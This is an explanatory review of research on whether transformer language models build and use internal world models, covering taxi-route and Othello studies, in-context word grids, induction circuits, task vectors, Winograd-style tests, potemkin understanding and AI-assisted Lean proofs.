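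In 300 puzzles, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed these directions so that the digit the model was about to place seemed to be in the row, column and box already. Edits in the middle layers changed the model's first choice in more than 99 per cent of cases. After edits at the fourth layer, the new choice was a valid move on the original grid 73 per cent of the time, so the edit had usually redirected the model and not just disrupted it.

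They also found how the model fills a cell that has only one possible digit. Of the neurons in the last feed-forward network, 91 respond when a particular cell has a single candidate left, and together they cover all 81 cells. Each raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about the same amount. By then the correct digit nearly always has the highest score of the nine, so the model chooses it. When two cells were ready to fill and the researchers disabled the neurons for the one the model was about to choose, the probability of that move fell by 0.59. This is an unusually complete account of how a transformer reaches a decision, though it covers only one small model and one puzzle.

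### The same-state test

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with seven columns, each holding up to 1,000 discs, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

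They propose a stricter test. If two sequences lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are possible after both, so a model that tracks the state should accept the same continuations after each. If two sequences lead to different states, some continuation should be possible after one but not the other.

A street with five corners, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, is enough to show how this works. A taxi starts at corner 1 and moves one corner east (E) or west (W) at a time. The routes E, E, W and E, W, E both end at corner 2. From there, the taxi can go west once, to corner 1, but not twice. Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities:

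| Route so far | Probability of W | Probability of a second W |
|---|---|---|
| E, E, W | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| E, W, E | 0.5 | 0.05 |

After the first W, the model's top prediction is east on both routes, which is legal, so the model passes an ordinary test. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 0.01. By that measure, the model accepts "W, W" after one route but not the other, so it treats the same corner as two different places.

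One step isn't always enough to tell states apart. In the example, corners 2 and 3 both allow a move in either direction. The shortest continuation that separates them is "W, W", which is possible from corner 3 but not from corner 2.

Checking every continuation would take too long, so for each pair of routes to the same state, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route and checked them after the other. The test was strict because a single disagreement counted as a failure.

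### The taxi models and their map

Vafa and colleagues trained GPT models on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks. The first model found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time between origins and destinations it had never seen together.

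| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Same state, same continuations | Differences between states detected | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows results when each of a model's turns had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with a random legal one. The models trained on shortest routes almost always failed after such detours. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own mistakes, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional slips in an otherwise sound map.

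Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98 per cent on the same test. A version that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on about 110,000 championship games scored zero, although its top prediction was legal about 95 per cent of the time. Random play reaches many positions that good players avoid, and the set of random games was also far larger, so either difference could explain the result.

### A good map that the model misreads

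Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the 48-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model had a far better internal map than its routes suggested. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the hidden states at layer 18 with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Probes also correctly predicted where a legal turn would lead in 89 per cent of cases, including turns the taxi didn't take.

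They then edited the model's record of the taxi's position. At an intersection one turn away from the destination, they subtracted the vector for that intersection and added the vector for another, also one turn away but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 per cent of cases when they used the vector for a random intersection instead. The model therefore uses its record of the taxi's position to choose a turn.

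The model uses a separate signal for the direction of the destination to choose between legal turns. When the researchers removed this signal, more than 99 per cent of turns remained legal, but the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

The trouble arises because the vectors for thousands of intersections overlap, with most of their variation in 244 of the 1,600 dimensions. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly late in long trips, when the taxi is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of all situations in ordinary routes and 5.4 per cent in routes like the ones behind the strange map, but they accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal turns.

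The same weakness affects the same-state test. Among 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, the hidden states identified the right intersection after both routes every time, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers kept the routes but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 98 to 17 per cent. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can produce a long continuation without errors. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses an adjusted version, in which the pairs don't require longer planning than the training routes did.

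Beckmann and colleagues show convincingly that this model has a map of Manhattan, but Vafa and colleagues were right that it can't be relied on. Continually strengthening the signal for the true position only raised the same-state score from 52 to 69 per cent. Vafa and colleagues' verdict is also much better supported for the models trained on shortest routes. In the one trained without simulated traffic, only 13 per cent of intersections could be identified with the same accuracy.

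### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict a sequence well by using regularities other than the ones that produced it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's force law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

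They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using a small number of examples. Newton's law is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in the model's predictions for each of five sets of solar systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities did the same task, the program recovered Newton's law.

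Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to the set-up. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, whose embeddings start out random, so it had to learn which numbers are close together. They found that it had learned this only roughly, and it could not compute the force without accurate distances. They trained transformers on plain numbers instead, with some noise added to make the predictions more stable. Models with a long context fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while models limited to the immediate past represented forces, because the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one under Newton's laws. Their test was easier, with one planet and a fixed sun, but it shows that the same kind of network can learn either account.

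Another objection is that the extra training may have damaged the physics in the model. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports that accurate models of physical systems encode physical quantities that a linear probe can read, and that further training can destroy this encoding. That is a good reason not to infer from the strange force laws that the original model contained no physics. But Vafa and colleagues were testing whether the model would apply the physics to a new task, and a probe can't test that.

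Their experiments on Othello suggest that such models instead learn enough of the state to predict what could come next. When they trained a model that could already predict moves to output the whole board, the board was often wrong, but the legal moves on it were frequently the same as on the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found a milder form of this in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors. They see an advantage in it, since confusing two such intersections does no immediate harm.

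### From games to ordinary text

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn more than surface statistics. It doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text represents the situations the text describes. A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, while a story leaves out most of what happens and may contain mistakes or lies. People also write for a purpose, so text resembles championship games and shortest routes more than random moves, although a large language model's training data are far more varied than either.

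Models trained on text might also learn only as much about a situation as they usually need to predict the next word. The remove tag in CodeLlama-13B, which causes errors when a story has two identical objects, fits this description.

Because a language model has to deal with countless kinds of situation, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers can hope to find only *local* world models in it, each of which works for a limited range of inputs. They also warn against accepting every map that a probe finds. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that language models contain linear representations of where places are. But counts of which words occur together already contain some geographical information, so it would take more work to show that the models had learned these maps in the sense of the definition.

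Vafa and colleagues applied the same-state test to language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. They gave a model two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible, and asked after each set whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but its answers agreed across the two sets of clues in only 21 per cent of cases. Llama-3-70B solved 98 per cent of those puzzles and gave consistent answers in 25 per cent of cases. Newer models may well do better, but for these two, solving a puzzle was poor evidence that they would treat two descriptions of the same situation alike.

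## New meanings defined inside the prompt

The taxi models built their map of Manhattan during training. A language model can also pick up new patterns from its prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. This matters for comprehension because texts often use familiar words with new meanings. For example, if a product in the prompt is called Strawberry, a reader should stop thinking of the fruit.

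### Everyday words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 everyday words, such as "apple", "milk" and "plane", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A program then moved around the grid one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and listed the words it passed: "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera" and so on. Llama-3.1-8B received only this list and had to predict a word next to the last one on the grid.

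The researchers averaged the hidden states of each word's recent occurrences, then plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most, called principal components. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like a slightly distorted version of the grid. Rings and honeycomb patterns also appeared, as did similar plots in Gemma 2 models. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other at layer 26, matching their assigned positions in the ring.

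The usual meanings remain when a prompt defines new ones. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle. When Park and colleagues arranged the days in a scrambled ring, the normal circle remained in the first two principal components and the scrambled one appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted neighbours in the scrambled ring well.

### Measuring the grid

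Plots can mislead, so Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the average hidden state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

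Suppose a 2-by-2 grid has "apple" and "car" in the top row and "plane" and "milk" in the bottom row. Before the walk, the hidden states reflect the words' ordinary meanings. In made-up coordinates, the two foods are close together at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the two vehicles are at (2, 0) and (2, 1). After the walk, the four words are at the corners of a square, arranged as they are on the grid.

| Pair | Neighbours? | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
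|---|---|---|---|
| apple, car | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| apple, plane | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| milk, car | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| milk, plane | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| apple, milk | No | 1 | 2 |
| car, plane | No | 1 | 2 |

The energy falls from 18/20, or 0.9, to 4/8, or 0.5. If all six distances were equal, it would be 0.67.

Lepori and colleagues also use distance correlation, which compares the distance between two words' hidden states with the number of steps between the words on the grid. It includes every pair, so it also measures whether words far apart on the grid have hidden states that are far apart. In the example, the correlation rises from −0.98 to 1.

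In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it. In a preliminary test, they changed the last word's hidden state along two principal components to match another word's position. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the edit. Changing three components raised the first figure to 68 per cent.

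### Copying earlier pairs

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit, studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022), combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. Induction heads then attend to positions where the preceding word matches the current one, and copy the word at that position. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a grid walk this prediction is always valid, because consecutive words are always neighbours.

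Arditi tested this by switching off some of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Normally the model gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. That fell to about 0.40 without the 32 strongest induction heads and to about 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, but only to about 0.85 without 32 random others. The plot still looked like a grid with the induction heads off, despite the much worse predictions, but lost that shape with the previous-token heads off.

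Previous-token heads could produce the grid without any inference about a layout. Over a long walk, each word follows all its neighbours about equally often, so its average hidden state contains a blend of them:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j ,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, and a clear 4-by-4 grid appeared.

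The 2-by-2 grid shows why. Let $a$, $c$, $p$ and $m$ be the vectors for "apple", "car", "plane" and "milk", all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, so that all pairs start equally far apart. After mixing, "apple" is $a+\tfrac12(c+p)$ and "car" is $c+\tfrac12(a+m)$. Their difference is $\tfrac12(a-c+p-m)$, which has squared length 1. "Milk" is $m+\tfrac12(c+p)$, so its difference from "apple" is $a-m$, which has squared length 2. The other pairs work out the same way, so the four words form a square.

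Park and colleagues had considered and rejected copying as an explanation, because Llama's accuracy did not rise as it would if the model could copy a word's neighbours after seeing the word once or twice. But this rules out only copying that works after so few occurrences. Arditi acknowledges a more serious difficulty, which is that previous-token heads work from the start of the text, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many words. Real heads also transform what they copy, so the formula is a simplification.

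### Is there more than copying?

In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the grid or only produces it as a by-product. Removing the three directions that held most of the grid lowered the probability on valid words from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random directions made no difference. Switching off the 32 strongest copying heads lowered it to 28 per cent, and removing the grid as well lowered it to 20 per cent, close to the 18.8 per cent expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the copying heads are responsible for most of the model's success at predicting valid words, and that the grid is part of the mechanism they use.

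Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks over a grid and a ring that used the same words. When the mix was equal, both layouts appeared in Llama's hidden states, in separate directions. In another test, they replaced the hidden state at the last word of a ring walk with one from a grid walk ending in the same word. At layer 30, this moved the model's preference 99 per cent of the way from ring neighbours to grid neighbours, including some whose link to the last word had never appeared in the ring walk. The researchers infer that the model represents the layout as well as copying word pairs. But the transplant is weak evidence for this, because the 1,400-word grid walk would almost certainly have contained those links, and the hidden state could have carried over words copied from it.

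Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They gave each square of a grid four related words, such as four foods, and showed one at random whenever the walk reached that square, but certain pairs of words from neighbouring squares never appeared together. Gemma-2-27B still favoured these missing neighbours over words from elsewhere on the grid, though less strongly than neighbours that had appeared together. Copying exact pairs can't explain this, but a looser kind of copying might, since words on the same square already had similar meanings.

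Hosseini and colleagues also found that the effect of context on geometry depends on the task. They measured the angle between successive steps as the hidden state moves from one token to the next. In ordinary text and grid walks, more context made this path straighter in the middle layers, and predictions improved as the path straightened. In lists of questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, the path straightened over the repeated formatting between question and answer but not over the answers, even when they were correct. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context, although they did not intervene on the hidden states. Studying grid walks may therefore be of little help in understanding how a model learns from worked examples.

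### Asking for something other than the next word

Lepori and colleagues designed tasks that rely more on a map, because a model can predict the next word of a walk without one. They tested three Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, all trained to follow instructions. Each layout was a grid or line of 16 or 25 words.

One test changed only how soon the model had to predict the next word of the walk. In the first version, the walk was at the start of the model's reply, and the model continued it. In the second, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the first version but struggled in the second, even with walks of 1,500 words. Poorer representations can't explain the difference, because the energy and distance correlation were about the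 same in both versions, and if anything slightly better in the second.

Copying would explain this result well. An induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token. After the walk ends, the current token is a formatting marker instead of the walk's last word, so the head has no useful pair to copy.

In the harder test, the prompt follows the walk with examples that pair a word with the one two squares below it, and the model has to apply the same rule to a new word. These words never appear next to each other in the walk, so the model has to use their positions on the grid. Other versions use one square down, or two down and one across.

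The open-weight models did badly on most versions. Their best results on grids were about 40 per cent, for one and two steps down on the 4-by-4 grid, but simple guessing would be right about a third of the time on either. For one step down, a model could pick any word that had appeared next to the given one. For two steps down, it could pick any word not already used in the examples or the question. Only eight pairs on this grid fit the two-step rule, and together they use each of the 16 words once. The prompt shows six of them, so a new question has three possible answers.

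The models could follow the rule if they were given the layout. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid. The researchers also measured the hidden states of the same words in the examples and found that the grid was less clear there than during the walk. The layout had apparently not carried over to the examples, where the model had to use it.

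### Reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which write a chain of thought before they answer. Some of them did much better than the open-weight models when the words were on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, both Gemini models were almost perfect, so the rule was not what made grids hard for them.

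The researchers can't see the Gemini models' hidden states, so they asked the models to describe the layout behind a walk. An answer counted as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put every word in the wrong place. The models often, but not always, passed this lenient test. Telling them the grid's size and the general form of the rule improved their results on the main task, but they still made mistakes.

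It is unclear how much the written reasoning helped. Limiting it generally made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better on grids.

### What a task vector can carry

A prompt can also convey an operation, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →". Researchers save the hidden state at the last arrow, which they call a task vector, and insert it at the arrow in a new prompt such as "big →". If the vector encodes the task, the model can answer without seeing the examples.

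Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single example, made by blending the original ones. They support this with a mathematical analysis of simplified transformers without softmax. A one-layer version predicts the answer to a new input $x$ as

$$\hat y\propto\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

so each example contributes its output $y_i$ in proportion to how well its input $x_i$ matches $x$. Suppose the task is to swap two words, with one example from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With both examples available, the formula gives the right answer for each word. If a task vector blends them into one example, from (1, 1) to (1, 1), the answer to either word is (1, 1). A single example can only ever produce multiples of its own output. Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would therefore fail on some one-to-one mappings, and confirmed this in real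 language models. Inserting several vectors into a prompt with examples improved results on a range of tasks.

In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, Jhingran (2026) replaced the fixed vector with a small trained network. The network takes a summary of the examples' hidden states and calculates a separate adjustment for each new word. The table compares its accuracy in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, with that of ordinary ten-example prompts. Fixed task vectors gave the correct answer at most 10 per cent of the time.

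| Task | Trained network | Ten examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| walk → walking | 84% | 89% |
| walked → walk | 85% | 13% |
| cats → cat | 78% | 48% |
| hot → cold | 35% | 80% |

The second row shows that GPT-2 XL could change the past tense to the present, although ten examples rarely got it to do so. Jhingran concludes that rules can be moved out of the prompt but arbitrary pairings can't, because the network cannot supply a list of pairs that the model lacks. But GPT-2 XL evidently knew many opposites, since it got 80 per cent right with examples, so the network may have been unable to bring out this knowledge.

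The network also couldn't convey a new operation. The smaller GPT-2 Large was using the summary, since its accuracy fell to 6 per cent or less when it received the one for the wrong task. But when Jhingran left a task out of the training, accuracy on that task was almost zero. The summary therefore selected an operation that the network had already been trained on.

### Representations that stay idle

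Lepori and colleagues call a decodable representation inert for a task if the model doesn't use it, so the same representation can be inert for one task and active for another. Ransome's experiment shows that Llama uses part of the grid to predict the next word of a walk, while the open-weight models in the rule task seem to make little use of it. The second conclusion is tentative because Lepori and colleagues did not edit the grid during the rule task. A wrong answer shows that the model didn't use the grid well enough, but the grid may still have influenced the answer.

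A model's hidden states can contain a map that the model doesn't use, if the map is a side effect of something else. If Arditi is right, the grid in the hidden states comes mostly from attention heads that record which word came before, and its shape reflects the order of the words in the prompt. A clear plot of the grid would then be weak evidence that the model has worked out where the words are.

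Someone who had learned the layout could say which word is two squares below "apple" without having seen the two together. By that standard, the open-weight models had not understood the words' new positions, even though researchers could read the positions from their hidden states. This does not show a general failure to take on new meanings, because a long random walk is an unusual way to explain anything. Most texts state what a new term means, as the prompts with coordinates did. The grid also lacks evidence like the swap of "France" for "China" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a single edit changed the answers to several kinds of question.

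## What correct and incorrect answers show

Most arguments about whether GPT models understand text rest on the models' answers. Developers keep the parameters of the strongest models private, so outsiders can usually examine only what the models write. But a right answer is evidence of comprehension only if a model that hadn't understood the text would probably have got it wrong.

### Right for the wrong reason

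The simplest explanation for a correct answer, other than comprehension, is memory. If the question and its answer were in the training data, the model may just be repeating the answer. Researchers guard against this by writing new questions or changing the names and numbers in old ones.

A model can also match words instead of working out what they say:

> The nurse who called the pilot was late.

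Given the sentence "The nurse who met the pilot was late" and the question "Was the pilot late?", a model that looks for overlapping words would answer yes, because "the pilot was late" appears in the sentence in that order. The correct answer is no, since the sentence says that the nurse was late. A test can detect this strategy only if it includes items where the overlap points to the wrong answer.

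In multiple-choice tests, the options can contain clues, because people who write questions tend to make the right answer longer or more precise than the wrong ones. One way to check for this is to give a model only the options, without the passage. If it picks the right one out of four 45 per cent of the time, reading the passage accounts for much less of a 60 per cent score on the full test than it seems to.

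Shortcut learning occurs when a network learns a rule that works on its training data instead of the ability researchers wanted it to learn. Training adjusts the parameters towards whatever predicts the answer, and a shortcut may predict it almost as well as comprehension would. New questions from the same source won't expose the shortcut, because they contain the same clues.

### The trophy and the suitcase

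In 2012, Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test designed to defeat shortcuts, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, quotes a popular example:

> The trophy did not fit into the suitcase because it was too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", "it" is the suitcase. If "large" replaces "small", "it" becomes the trophy. Simple rules, such as choosing the nearest noun, resolve many pronouns in ordinary text, but they fail here because the two sentences differ only in the last word. A rule that ignores this word gives the same answer for both, so it scores 50 per cent on single sentences and zero if both sentences of a pair have to be right. The pair is meant to be solved by knowing that things have to be smaller than their containers.

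Language models solved these problems without any component designed specifically for pronouns. A researcher can replace "it" with each candidate and see which version gets the higher probability from the model, "because the suitcase was too small" or "because the trophy was too small". In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced Winogrande, a collection of thousands of similar problems. A model trained on it got about 90 per cent of the 273 original problems right.

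Some problems of this type turned out to be solvable by word association. If a sentence about lions and zebras ends in "because they were predators", a model can choose lions from the association between lions and predators, without using the rest of the sentence. The original problems have also been on the web for years, so newer models have probably been trained on the answers.

Porada objects more generally that using hard problems as a test assumes that any system able to solve them can also do the ordinary task. Porada compared results on Winograd-style problems with results on pronouns in ordinary documents and found that language-model methods that raised scores on one kind of test did not necessarily raise them on the other.

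Social scientists call a measurement valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. One sign of validity is that different measures of the same ability agree. Porada compared seven collections of documents in which people had marked which expressions refer to the same thing, and found that models ranked differently from one collection to another. The collections also define "the same thing" differently, so a high score may partly show that a model has learned one collection's conventions.

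Changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer is more informative. In one Winogrande problem, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school". Replacing "Robert" with "my friend" should not change who "he" is. In Porada's experiments on the plausibility of events, systems could rate it highly plausible that a person breathes but not that a dentist does. These experiments used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that isn't a GPT model, so this mistake is weak evidence about current systems.

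Porada concluded that language models are strong on standard tests but fragile when conditions change, and a newer paper supports this. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) reports tests of 16 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Gemma and Llama families. The researchers asked for the same fact or calculation in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages. The models then gave wrong answers to some questions they had previously answered correctly, and their hidden states shifted towards facts associated with the wrong answers.

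### Defining a concept and using it

Porada questions the assumption that success on a few well-chosen test items shows a wider ability. School exams are based on the same assumption. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain why this assumption works for people but may not work for models.

They describe a person's idea of a concept as a function $f$, where $f(x)$ is 1 if the person would accept $x$ as a valid use of the concept and 0 if not. The correct function is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all the ideas that people actually have. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of questions $S$ for which

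$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^* .$$

An exam for people is a valid test of a model only if any misunderstanding the model might have is one that a person could have too. Suppose people only ever have three ideas of a haiku: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which is correct; three lines of 5, 8 and 5; or any three lines. One question is then enough to test a person, because anyone who rejects a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables must have the correct idea. But a model might reject that poem and accept one with lines of 4, 7 and 5, a pair of answers that fits none of the three ideas. It would pass the test without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

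To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were right 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text or a game so that it became an example or stopped being one.

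| Wrong answers after a correct definition | Recognising examples | Writing examples | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In tests by Mancoridis and colleagues, models gave wrong answers to 27.5 per cent of yes-or-no questions about recognising examples. The paper doubles this error rate to 0.55 so that guessing scores 1, which puts the models about halfway between guessing and a perfect score of 0. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't.

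### Whether people have the same gap

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would give this combination of answers. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The Mancoridis study has no human results for comparison, only examples of mistakes the researchers think people who understood the concept wouldn't make. The post's author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, which seems right for haikus but less certain for mixed-strategy equilibria.

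Another weakness of the definition of a potemkin is that it treats every mistake as a misunderstanding. Someone who knows exactly what a Shakespearean sonnet is may still misplace a stress when writing one. GPT-4o's failed rhyme could be a similar slip. It wrote the lines one word at a time and couldn't revise them, so it isn't very surprising that it identified the problem only afterwards.

Some of the tasks measure more than understanding of a concept. For game theory, models had to produce tables of payoffs under conditions such as using every number only once. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed on every concept they had defined correctly, but this may have as much to do with keeping track of the numbers as with understanding the concepts. For psychological biases, models had to judge whether people posting on Reddit showed a particular bias, and the correct answer was the majority view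 of three psychologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers differed from that view 31 per cent of the time, yet experts found no fault with any of the examples of biases it wrote or any of its edits, so some of the disagreement probably comes from posts that are hard to judge.

In a further experiment that didn't depend on outside labels, the researchers asked each model to write examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation which was which. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain if it had a stable idea of each concept. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so only 1.5 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 2 per cent. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from answering without reasoning.

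For their last measure, each model wrote new exam questions, produced right and subtly wrong answers to them, and then graded those answers. On average, the grade differed from the expected one 31 per cent of the time, and for o3-mini the figure was 33 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, although it had been the second most inconsistent model in the previous experiment. Two measures of the same thing should not rank models so differently, so by Porada's standard at least one of them is measuring something else.

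### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin tests on models from 2026, but several studies have looked for similar gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests both whether models can say what a character knows and whether they can use that information to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one set of short stories, a Llama model was right 99.4 per cent of the time about what characters knew, but only 27.5 per cent of the time when it had to apply this information. The researchers could partly close the gap, so the models had some ability they weren't using. On another set of stories, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at one of the applied tasks than at saying what characters knew. Because the gap varies so much, it doesn't seem to reflect a general inability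 to apply knowledge.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models whether falsified definitions of technical terms were correct. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One definition left out that a computer loads pages of memory only when a program refers to them. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the missing condition in its reasoning, then rated the definition correct.

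This is almost the reverse of a potemkin, because Opus 4.6 evidently knew the concept. It did poorly at separating its own knowledge from what was written. That matters more for reading than a failed rhyme, although people also overlook missing words when they know how a sentence is supposed to read.

Wrong answers can also come from a badly written question. The 2025 GSM-Symbolic study changed primary-school mathematics problems, for example by swapping names and numbers or adding a detail meant to be irrelevant. Models did worse, and the study concluded that they were matching patterns rather than reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 rerun on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. The drop appeared again, but it was much smaller without the problems in which the extra detail might reasonably affect the answer. A careful reader might also assume that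 a detail in a problem is there for a reason.

### Proofs nobody could have copied

The best evidence that models can do more than repeat or imitate comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more than people have ever written in Lean.

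The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already checked that the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, is correct. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the steps. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

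Another success came in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formulated the results fully in Lean (Computational Complexity, 2026).

These proofs refute the idea that a model can only look up stored replies, like Ned Block's imaginary machine, because no earlier proofs existed to store. They also refute the idea that models only produce text that sounds right, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs even when they sound convincing.

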